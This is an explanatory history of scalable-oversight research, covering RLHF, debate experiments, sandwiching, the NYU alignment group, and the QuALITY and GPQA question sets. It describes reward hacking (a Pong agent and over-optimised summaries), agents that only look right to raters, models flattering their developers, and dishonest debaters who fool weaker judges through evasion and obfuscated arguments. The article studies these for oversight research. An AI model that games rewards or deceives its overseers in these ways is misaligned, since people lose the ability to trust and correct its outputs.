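# How human-feedback and debate experiments spread from AI labs to university language-processing groups

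## What was proposed and tested before the universities joined

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system on tasks where the system knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor. Someone who cannot read code but must judge whether a program is safe to run faces a small version of this problem. Between 2016 and 2021, a handful of researchers, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, devised ways for people to supervise such systems and tested some of them on video games, Reddit posts and physics puzzles. University groups in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, then turned these ideas into question sets and controlled experiments. The most active group was at New York University (NYU).

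*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for supervising a system whose objective is, in the abstract's words, "too expensive to evaluate frequently". A person could check the system's work, but not every time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for a different problem, supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More checks do little to solve that problem, because the checker cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is still no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs do use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the simpler method that this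 line of work starts from.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well when somebody can write the reward down, as in a game with a score, and badly for a robot that has to scramble an egg. RLHF puts people's judgements where the formula would have been. The idea was not new in 2017, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, made it cheap enough to train large neural networks. Their method runs in a loop:

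1. The agent (a game player or a simulated robot) acts. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of behaviour, and the clip with the higher total is the one it expects a person to prefer.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, and the loop starts again.

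The link between scores and choices works like the rating system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed scores of two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, since people slip however obvious the choice is.

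With 700 human comparisons the method came close, on most of eight simulated robotics tasks, to agents that trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were patchier. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but the one playing Qbert never beat the first level, perhaps because one-second clips of Qbert are hard to follow. The showpiece was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time, although nobody had written a reward for backflips. (The authors supplied those comparisons themselves.)

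The same paper reported a failure that matters more for what came later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. This happened because the agent was maximising a reward model that captured only part of what the raters wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took the loop to language. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, 64,832 pairs in all, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would choose. The language model then trained against this reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the version that had learned by imitating human summaries:

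$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the probability that each version of the language model assigns to that summary, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the figure by only about five points.

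The penalty proved necessary. As the team weakened it and models optimised more strongly for the reward, labellers at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. The same kind of failure had occurred earlier in Pong.

The summarisation work also shows how much care good feedback takes. Earlier work at OpenAI had produced summaries that labellers liked but researchers did not. So the team wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). But this quality control depended on researchers being able to read a short Reddit post and judge which summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues said they most wanted to work next on tasks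 where people "can't easily evaluate" the output.

On such tasks, RLHF trains a system towards whatever raters rate highly, which is the truth only as long as raters can recognise it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, compared this to hiring a physicist and paying for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson, which gives the physicist an incentive to be lazy and plausible. They also mentioned an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that had learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip the rater saw. Adding raters does not reliably help. Random errors average out over many raters, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that mistakes can be correlated across raters. The reward model then learns any misconception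 that all the raters share.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI system to point out to a human rater flaws in the first system's answer that the rater could not see alone. The first system could then reply.

In their game, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge, who knows less than either agent, decides which one said the most useful true things. That agent wins, the other loses, and training rewards only winning. The method depends on an assumption the three researchers stated explicitly, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this holds is an empirical question to be settled case by case.

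"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali is winning because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this exchange, not a survey of beaches, prices and flight times. Because each agent picks its strongest available reply, one line of argument can stand in for the whole tree of arguments they might have had.

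Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, addresses how far this can go in principle. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, too many for any judge to count. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false as well, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range this way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who can only make quick checks of finished answers can settle the problems in the class NP. By watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the far larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. They offered this only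 as an analogy, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know which half is false.

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and involved no language or people. The judge was a neural network trained to guess the digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing one pixel each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

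| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The right-hand column shows the result people remember. The scoring favored the liar, because the experimenters played one game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as lost if any lie worked. Still, much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. With four pixels, a liar who could change its answer partway through cut the benefit of debate from 37 points to less than 12. The setting was also more favorable to debate than ordinary argument is, since every piece of evidence was true and the judge had no prior opinions to flatter.

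In May 2018, OpenAI opened a prototype website to the public where people could try debate themselves. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, only the rectangles the debaters draw and the single pixel each may reveal. The honest side usually won in informal play, but OpenAI left a formal experiment for later.

### Why two AI researchers asked for social scientists

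Nobody could determine from theory alone how well people would judge debates. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) described debate as an amplifier that would correct a good enough judge's biases and extend their reasoning, but would worsen the biases of a judge below some threshold. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold ordinary people fall on, and thought that finding out would require experiments.

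Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell suggested replacing the AI debaters with people. Two people who know the answer argue in front of a third who does not. This is a social science experiment with no machine learning in it, and machine learning researchers have little training in running one. Irving and Askell therefore wanted help from psychologists, economists and others with that training. They drew on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improves forecasters for a year or more. They thought it might be possible to find or train "superjudges" too. In the announcement on OpenAI's website, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time posts.

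The most practical part of the paper is a list of what a good debate task needs. The experimenters must know the true answer, or they cannot score the result. The false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a full proof must not fit within the length of the debate, or one side could write it out. The judge must be able to check some facts, and so could not settle a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Tone and timing should not reveal which debater is lying. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. Irving and Askell acknowledged that these requirements conflict, and their own trials show it. The cat-and-dog game meets many of them, but a judge can ruin it by asking each side to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is easy for an honest player and hard for a liar. In an informal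 debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in on the whole exchange sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding in time to correct it.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

OpenAI ran the all-human version in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues first had two people type statements of up to 350 characters to each other. They planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare the workers' accuracy with that of a judge who had read nothing and a judge who had read one explanation, of either the right answer or a wrong one. The second comparison was a forerunner of what later researchers called consultancy. They dropped the plan. The workers hurried, and even with sharper judges, who could question the debaters and spent about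 an hour on a problem, the debates did not work reliably.

So the team set a target instead: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than mathematics. One puzzle is about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it does not). The team wanted to improve the rules quickly, and checking results against a target is faster than measuring a difference between groups. But this gave them no measure of how much a debate had helped the judge if it fell short of the target.

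Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. One, when asked about an iceberg of uneven density, asked what "varying" meant and then raised a new question. To prevent this, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides make a few claims and attach objections to the other side's claims. The debate then moves to one disputed objection, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This stopped the evasions, but it is hard to be precise in 250 characters, and a liar could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, before the copy knows how the debate continued. (Among people, a pair of teammates can stand in for the copies.) A liar then has to settle every detail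 in advance or risk contradicting a copy.

The last problem, described by Barnes and Christiano (2020) in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, had no fix. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their example was RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says the number has prime factors and cites a mathematical test that proves it. The dishonest debater says it has none, claiming that there is no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number, which nobody has managed, and can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the test.

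Barnes and Christiano called this example simplistic, since a judge might well see that a proof about a test is easier to trust than a claim about every possible factor. They worried more about their physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for all of them. To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater finds a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds some of the claims are false, and even the dishonest debater does not know which. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is sound, while one debater says the remaining risk of error is small and the other says it is too large. A long honest argument looks practically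 the same to the judge.

This is the prime-counting game without the assumption that Bob always knows which half to attack. Debaters with limited time and computing power often will not know, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can then verify only arguments that are short enough to check or that hold up despite several errors.

The finding comes from a small group of people working on a small set of puzzles, and it is supported by worked examples rather than a measured rate at which the tactic beat judges. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that the tactic helped the liar in free-form debates, where easier tricks were available. But showing that a tactic exists does not require a large sample, and a later analysis, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, finds that natural designs for debates that break a problem into parts still run into the same theoretical problem.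 Debates between people cannot settle whether AI systems would discover the tactic in training. By then, Barnes and Christiano were considering other approaches, which they thought were better suited to theory or machine learning experiments than to work with human subjects.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave grants for AI safety research, proposed a kind of experiment that did not depend on debate. She said in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that she was not speaking for the foundation and that it was not inviting grant applications on the topic.

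Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit would. But when someone asked it for advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. The problem was how people who knew less medicine than the model could get the best advice it was able to give, and how they would know they had got it.

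Sandwiching makes this measurable. The experimenter chooses a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For medical advice, doctors would be better than the model and laypeople worse. The laypeople try to get expert-quality work out of the model without the doctors' help, using whatever method the experimenter wants to test. The doctors then judge whether they succeeded. Cotra listed projects in other fields. People who cannot program would train a model to write code, people who know little economics or physics would train one to answer long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages would train a translator. To help them, she suggested models that explain technical terms, splitting a problem among many people, and better training for the human workers. The summarisation work was only a start by this standard, because its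 models wrote better summaries than the posters had but hardly exceeded what the labellers could judge.

The medical case depends on whether a model like GPT-3 distinguishes sound medicine from the nonsense in its training data, which is hard to know in advance. If it doesn't, laypeople cannot draw correct answers out of it, and someone with medical knowledge has to supply them. Sandwiching also differs from the situation it stands for, because it needs experts who are better than the model, and the worry behind scalable oversight is that someday there will be none.

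Cotra observed that this kind of work was very recent and had taken place mostly in industry labs. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, which required more than access to a model. OpenAI's debate team had found just a few physics puzzles it was really happy with, because each needed debaters who understood it deeply, judges who did not, and a single right answer that survived scrutiny. Irving and Askell's conditions require many more such questions. The OpenAI team had paid contractors and briefly planned to use Mechanical Turk workers, but the researchers did much of the testing among themselves. Because the team gave up its baselines, it did not settle whether a judge who follows a debate does any better than one who hears from a single expert, which is the first thing a sceptic would ask.

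## How university language groups took up the problem

OpenAI's debate team had run short of good questions, and university language researchers had spent years writing questions in bulk. As a doctoral student at Stanford, Samuel Bowman helped build a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs in eight to ten weeks. He showed online workers a sentence and asked them to write one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Researchers could then test whether a neural network could tell the three apart. In 2016 he moved to NYU, where he helped build GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that much of the field used to compare its systems.

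Progress on GLUE surprised its makers. In a 2023 interview with Chris Potts (*Podcast episode*), Bowman recalled hoping that scores would climb slowly. One of the nine tasks was a set of puzzles that required common sense to tell what a pronoun referred to. The first papers on GLUE left this task out as impossible, but better-trained versions of the same systems soon began to do well on it.

### The underclaiming paper

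In October 2021 Bowman posted a paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, published it in 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bowman complained that language researchers, tired of hype, had started to describe their best systems as weaker than they were, which he called underclaiming.

Some of Bowman's examples were failures of old systems that people cited as failures of new ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to the passages in a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the altered passages, but papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed large language models. None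 of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT does slightly worse than chance on the pronoun puzzles, while DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design, gets 96% of them right. Much of the analysis could have been repeated on DeBERTa with little extra work.

Bowman also objected to how people used an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who claimed in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepted this if "meaning" is a link between words and the world outside language. But on that definition a program can translate well without access to meaning, and later papers cited the argument as if it showed that models perform badly. Another problem was test sets made up entirely of questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero on them however good it is. A careful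 person could also score zero on a set chosen against them in the same way, because people often disagree about the right answer to language questions.

Bowman thought that understating a system's abilities would backfire, even though it might seem harmless, or even useful if it discourages companies from deploying the system. A firm that screens job applications with a language model can see for itself whether the model is useful. If researchers have told the firm that the model understands nothing, it has little reason to believe them when they say the model is biased. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

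Bowman then turned to advanced AI, which language researchers rarely wrote about, and summarised the arguments that it could be catastrophic. Whoever builds it first might become answerable to nobody. A system might learn a slightly wrong version of its intended goal, and almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to gather power. Neural networks are also opaque enough that people may not see the danger coming. He considered none of these arguments conclusive, but said all had survived simple attempts to refute them. One foundation had already put more than $200 million into research on such risks. This research was turning towards language models, but the people doing it had little contact with language researchers. If their worries were sound, the field ought to change its priorities, and if the worries rested on a misunderstanding, language researchers could help correct it before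 it led to harmful regulation.

Bowman shared the paper the same day on the Alignment Forum, a website for people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said more directly there that he wrote it to introduce language researchers to the arguments about AI risk. He had concluded from conversations at conferences that a large majority of them either had never encountered these arguments or did not see how they related to language models. In the paper he attached the arguments to a debate about hype that the field was already having, so someone who read only the paper could easily mistake its pages on catastrophe for a supporting point.

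One forum reader thought Bowman had misjudged why papers underclaim. The reader argued that academics also underclaim in fields with no hype, often because a new method looks better beside a weak rival. One of Bowman's own examples fits this explanation, because it cited the argument about meaning to motivate its own training technique. Bowman agreed that his framing had been a little too charitable. The objection weakens his account of people's motives but not his complaint that they cite results inaccurately. It is unclear how common the problem is, because ten papers and a collection of striking quotations can show little more than that it exists.

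Potts, one of Bowman's former supervisors at Stanford, worried about the people who write to him wanting to use research models for work the models are quite unfit for. He feels an urge to tell them flatly not to, even if that undersells what is possible. Bowman replied that he had been writing for researchers, not the public, and that an honest evaluation would show that the models are unsuitable for most of those uses anyway.

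### A Berkeley researcher changes fields

Ruiqi Zhong, at the University of California, Berkeley, moved into scalable oversight the same year. Since 2018 he had worked on bias in algorithms, interpreting models and turning sentences into formal representations. In 2023 he explained his reasons to other language researchers in *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer and Why I am Working on It*.

He wanted AI to do things he could not do himself, in a way that still let him check the result. A few years earlier, the field had mostly trained systems to imitate human experts, which made the output easy to check against the experts' own work. Checking is much harder when a model writes, for example, a web application that implements an idea from a research paper on fairness and runs fast on specialised chips. The reviewer would have to be an expert in web development, fairness research and parallel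 programming.

Zhong also thought an academic could contribute more to oversight research than to work where success is a single number on a leaderboard. A company can win on a leaderboard by spending more on data and computing power. Oversight research has no agreed number, so people still have to work out what to measure and argue about whether the measurement is any good. He gave a forecast only near the end, where he said it was highly probable that within ten years companies could automate 90% of the cognitive work of the most capable experts, with no new ideas from universities. He therefore preferred to assume that capable systems were coming and work on controlling them, though he admitted that this would sound insane to some readers.

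Zhong explained his decision about two years after making it, and some of his evidence is newer than the decision. He illustrated growing risk with AutoGPT, a program that lets the model GPT-4 run commands on a computer, and neither existed in 2021. Like Bowman, he began with the reasons that sceptical colleagues were most likely to share. Documents of this kind are good evidence of what a researcher publicly committed to and which arguments he expected to persuade his peers, but much weaker evidence of which reason led to his decision. Zhong's point about leaderboards, for example, would have been a good reason to change fields even for someone with no fear of AI.

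### What other language researchers believed

Many of Zhong's colleagues shared his view of the competition. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Of those who took a side, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and 88% thought the field put too much effort into benchmark scores. The team, which included Bowman, also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They deliberately left the term undefined and told respondents to apply whatever definition they thought the field should use.

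| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for language researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

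These figures are high for a field whose members mostly did not know the arguments, by Bowman's account seven months earlier. But someone can find a catastrophe plausible without having read anything about alignment, and the survey had no question about how the catastrophe would happen. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed with the last statement more often than others. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups' answers might reflect the harm that technology already does to them.

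The sample is also a problem. The survey counted only people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished it, 327 qualified, about 5% of the 6,323 who were eligible. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the society's members, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. If people who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the figures are too high. The nuclear comparison tends to lower them, since some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

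Bowman presented the results to AI safety readers that August. The full title of his summary, *Survey of NLP Researchers* (Bowman, 2022), includes the words "major catastrophe plausible", although nearly two thirds of those who took a side had rejected that statement. The results suggest that a language researcher who raised the subject in 2022 would have found a good number of colleagues willing to listen. Respondents were not asked whether they would change their own work. Bowman also warned in a forum comment that academics were increasingly put off by "clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments for concern".

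### The NYU Alignment Research Group

Some people at NYU were working on alignment before there was a group for it. While finishing his doctorate there, Perez advertised in *Language Model Alignment Research Internships* for interns to start in early 2022 at $70 an hour. In April 2022 Bowman reported a first, negative result on debate, and in May he advertised for researchers. He planned a centre for empirical alignment work, mainly on large language models, inspired by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The first project would build on debate. For the most junior job, a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough of a qualification, and he was willing to match industry pay for the right person.

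He also told applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the first year because he was about to take a visiting position at Anthropic, an AI company whose founders include Dario Amodei, one of the three researchers who had proposed debate. He was therefore spending much of his time at a lab while he set up the university group.

Later in 2022, Bowman announced the NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG), which was smaller than a centre and had about a dozen researchers signed on. He explained that a university lab is mostly a label for a cluster of people in existing departments, and that he meant this label as a public commitment to choose research that addresses the risks. The group describes itself on its home page as "a set of researchers doing empirical work with language models".

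His case for the group was much blunter than the underclaiming paper. He thought that another decade or so of progress at the current rate could plausibly produce systems that behaved like humans in most aspects of language, reasoning and planning, but that nobody understood well enough to supervise. RLHF might not help, because a model that has enough information about its own situation may learn to tell its developers what they already believe. He considered debate and related methods among the better-vetted responses, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. He put them first among the group's projects, followed by sandwiching. The choice also suited his training, since many of the open problems in alignment looked to him like ordinary language research. He played down any tie to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, but acknowledged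 that people in it had helped bring these ideas to his attention.

Bowman had to defend the word "alignment" to other language researchers. He explained it to Potts using the example of BERT, which learns English and something about the world in its initial training. A second round then trains it for a particular task, and alignment is about that second round. Potts answered that everybody in the field already did this and that the new name was confusing. Bowman said the concept is useful for thinking about future systems, because one can imagine a model that is fully capable of doing what its user wants and still does not do it. He hoped the group would connect alignment researchers, most of them at companies and small non-profits, with mainstream language research.

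Its hiring followed the same idea. In the NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, a job advertisement from early 2023, Bowman described the work as scalable oversight and related problems. He required familiarity with both experimental language research and alignment, and listed experience in AI ethics, policy or human-computer interaction as an advantage. The job paid at least $90,000 a year for a renewable one-year term. It offered some cloud computing and access to more than thirty high-end graphics processors "on a good day", which is plenty for experiments on existing models but far too little to train a leading one.

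In the underclaiming paper, Bowman thanked Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google), Apple and the US National Science Foundation for financial support, and Michael and colleagues thanked the same three in the survey. Neither list includes Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Ajeya Cotra worked when she proposed sandwiching. It did provide the initial funding for the debate project, and Bowman separately reported data-collection grants from Open Philanthropy, Google and the National Science Foundation. The acknowledgements therefore list no AI safety funder for the underclaiming paper, in which he first put these risks to his field. He did thank Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the inventors of debate, for conversations that had shaped its argument, so ideas were already spreading. His stated reasons and acknowledgements don't show whether he would have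 founded the group without Open Philanthropy's money.

The group still exists, but it is not entirely clear who runs it. In a July 2026 notice, *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance*, NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as its leaders. The last two are assistant professors of computer science and data science. Bowman says on his website, in a version older than the notice, that he led the group "during 2022-24", works at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU. He may have resumed the role, but it seems likelier that NYU was listing him as the founder and that Ren and He mostly run the group. The notice marked an unrestricted gift of $25,000 from Microsoft, a little over a quarter of the minimum yearly salary in the 2023 advertisement.

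## Question sets built to create an expertise gap

The experiments that Irving and Askell had in mind need questions that the experimenter can grade but the judge cannot answer alone. If the judge could answer without help, the experimenter can't learn anything about the supervision method from a high score. Researchers at NYU produced two sets of such questions, both far larger than OpenAI's stock of physics puzzles. QuALITY has 6,737 questions about long stories and articles. GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that highly trained people from other fields mostly get wrong, even with full web access.

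Oversight researchers adopted QuALITY, which started as a reading test for language models. GPQA was designed with oversight experiments in mind and became one of the most widely quoted tests of what models can do.

### Writing and checking QuALITY

In 2021 most of the best language models could take in only a few hundred words at a time. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) was designed to test whether a model had understood a long text as a whole. The best-known earlier question set of this kind drew its questions from summaries of books and films, which saved money but produced mostly short factual questions about famous works. Pang and colleagues instead paid people to read the full texts. Of the 381 texts, 285 were stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most of the others came from the magazine *Slate*. The texts averaged 5,159 tokens.

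The researchers hired 22 writers through the freelancing site Upwork from 169 applicants, 37 of whom did a paid trial. Half of those hired had taught English or literature, and two wrote novels. Two writers read each text and wrote ten questions each, with four possible answers per question. They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that passed three tests: most readers with unlimited time agreed with the writer's answer, most of them found the question clear, and most readers in a hurry got it wrong. The bonus therefore rewarded a gap between readers with and without enough time, which oversight researchers later needed. Writers earned the bonus on about four questions in ten, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour.

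Forty-five Mechanical Turk workers checked the questions, after passing a reading test that included some deliberately ambiguous questions. In the untimed check, they read the whole text, answered all twenty questions, and noted whether each had a single best answer. At least three people checked every question. A majority vote of these readers and the writer determined the official answer, which differed from the writer's own about 4% of the time. The final set excluded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. That left 6,737 of the original 7,620, at a cost of $9.10 each.

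In the timed check, a worker first read the question and its four options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the text. The worker had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords before it disappeared, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Five workers did this for each question. If most of them answered incorrectly, the question went into the hard subset, QuALITY-HARD, which has 3,360 questions. Accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last as workers got better at searching, so a question that counted as hard in an early round might not have in a later one.

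To measure how well people do with enough time, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions from the set. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the hard questions. The best model scored 55.4% overall, and no model scored above 46.7% on the hard questions.

In one of their control tests, a model that saw only the questions and options, without any text, still got 43.3%, when guessing would give 25%. Something in the wording of the options hinted at the right answer, so a judge who never saw the story might also start with an advantage. Human judges do not seem to have had one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Before reading any arguments, they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right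 in 91% of debates.

The official answers are a bigger limitation. More than a quarter of a sample of 500 questions required interpretation or a reading of symbolism, and a majority vote on such questions can be wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who could read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it a toss-up 10% of the time and leaned towards wrong another 3%. Michael and colleagues therefore estimated that even a judge who always followed the story would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

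### One question, with the story and without it

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a draft of QuALITY for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, so oversight researchers were using the question set before it was finished. They printed one question in full, which asks what showed that Si Pond, a space pilot, was humble. The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room, and the incorrect one is that he behaved quaintly at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

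Someone who has read the story can compare the two scenes, while anyone else must rely on two short arguments. The writer defending the right answer quotes Si enjoying a drink in the sort of place he used to dream about in his spacecraft, then looking flustered when a woman notices his space pin. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes Si's decision to retire on very little money instead of making two or three more trips, and a remark that he would have preferred something more tangible than a watch.

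All these quotations are genuine. A careful judge might object that wanting a more tangible reward is hardly humble, and that none of the quotations describes how Si behaved at the banquet. But without reading the story, the judge cannot rule out that another passage does.

Michael and colleagues never showed their judges the story, while Parrish and colleagues showed it for only 90 seconds, enough time to read fewer than 400 words at an ordinary speed. The time limit creates a weaker expertise gap than hiding the text, since a judge can still search for "gold watch" and read what surrounds it. Parrish and colleagues admitted that the limit made the task more artificial than they wanted, though in pilot runs accuracy was almost the same whether judges had 60 seconds or 120.

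The expertise gap depends on how much of the story a question requires. If one sentence settles the answer, a debater can quote it to the judge and close the gap. QuALITY's readers thought that a sentence or two was enough in about 19% of their ratings of hard questions, and that a third or more of the text was necessary in only 26%. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of long-text tests, reused 202 of the questions after correcting or deleting faulty ones, and reports that most of them can be solved by extracting paragraphs.

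Pang and colleagues had concluded the opposite from an experiment in which a program used the correct answer to find the most relevant sentences and passed them to a model. The best model still scored only 78.3%, about 15 points below people. But the models of 2021 were weak at reading comprehension, so they may have failed even when given the right sentences. L-Eval's description fits the readers' ratings better. Michael and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping every question that the original readers had marked as answerable from only a sentence or two.

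### GPQA and its outsiders

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues at NYU, including Pang and Bowman, released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. They hired specialists who had or were working towards doctorates to write difficult four-option questions in their own fields. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist tried the revised version.

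Three outsiders, also highly trained but in other sciences, then answered each question. They could search the web without restriction, earned large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than half an hour on a question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they got 34% right, nine points better than blind guessing, while the specialists got 65% and GPT-4 got 39%.

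| | QuALITY | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,737 | 448 |
| Cost per question | $9.10 | about $270 |
| People with the knowledge | 93.5% (read the text, majority of three) | 65% (specialists) |
| People without it | 48.2% (45 seconds) | 34% (web search) |
| Best model at release | 55.4% | 39% |

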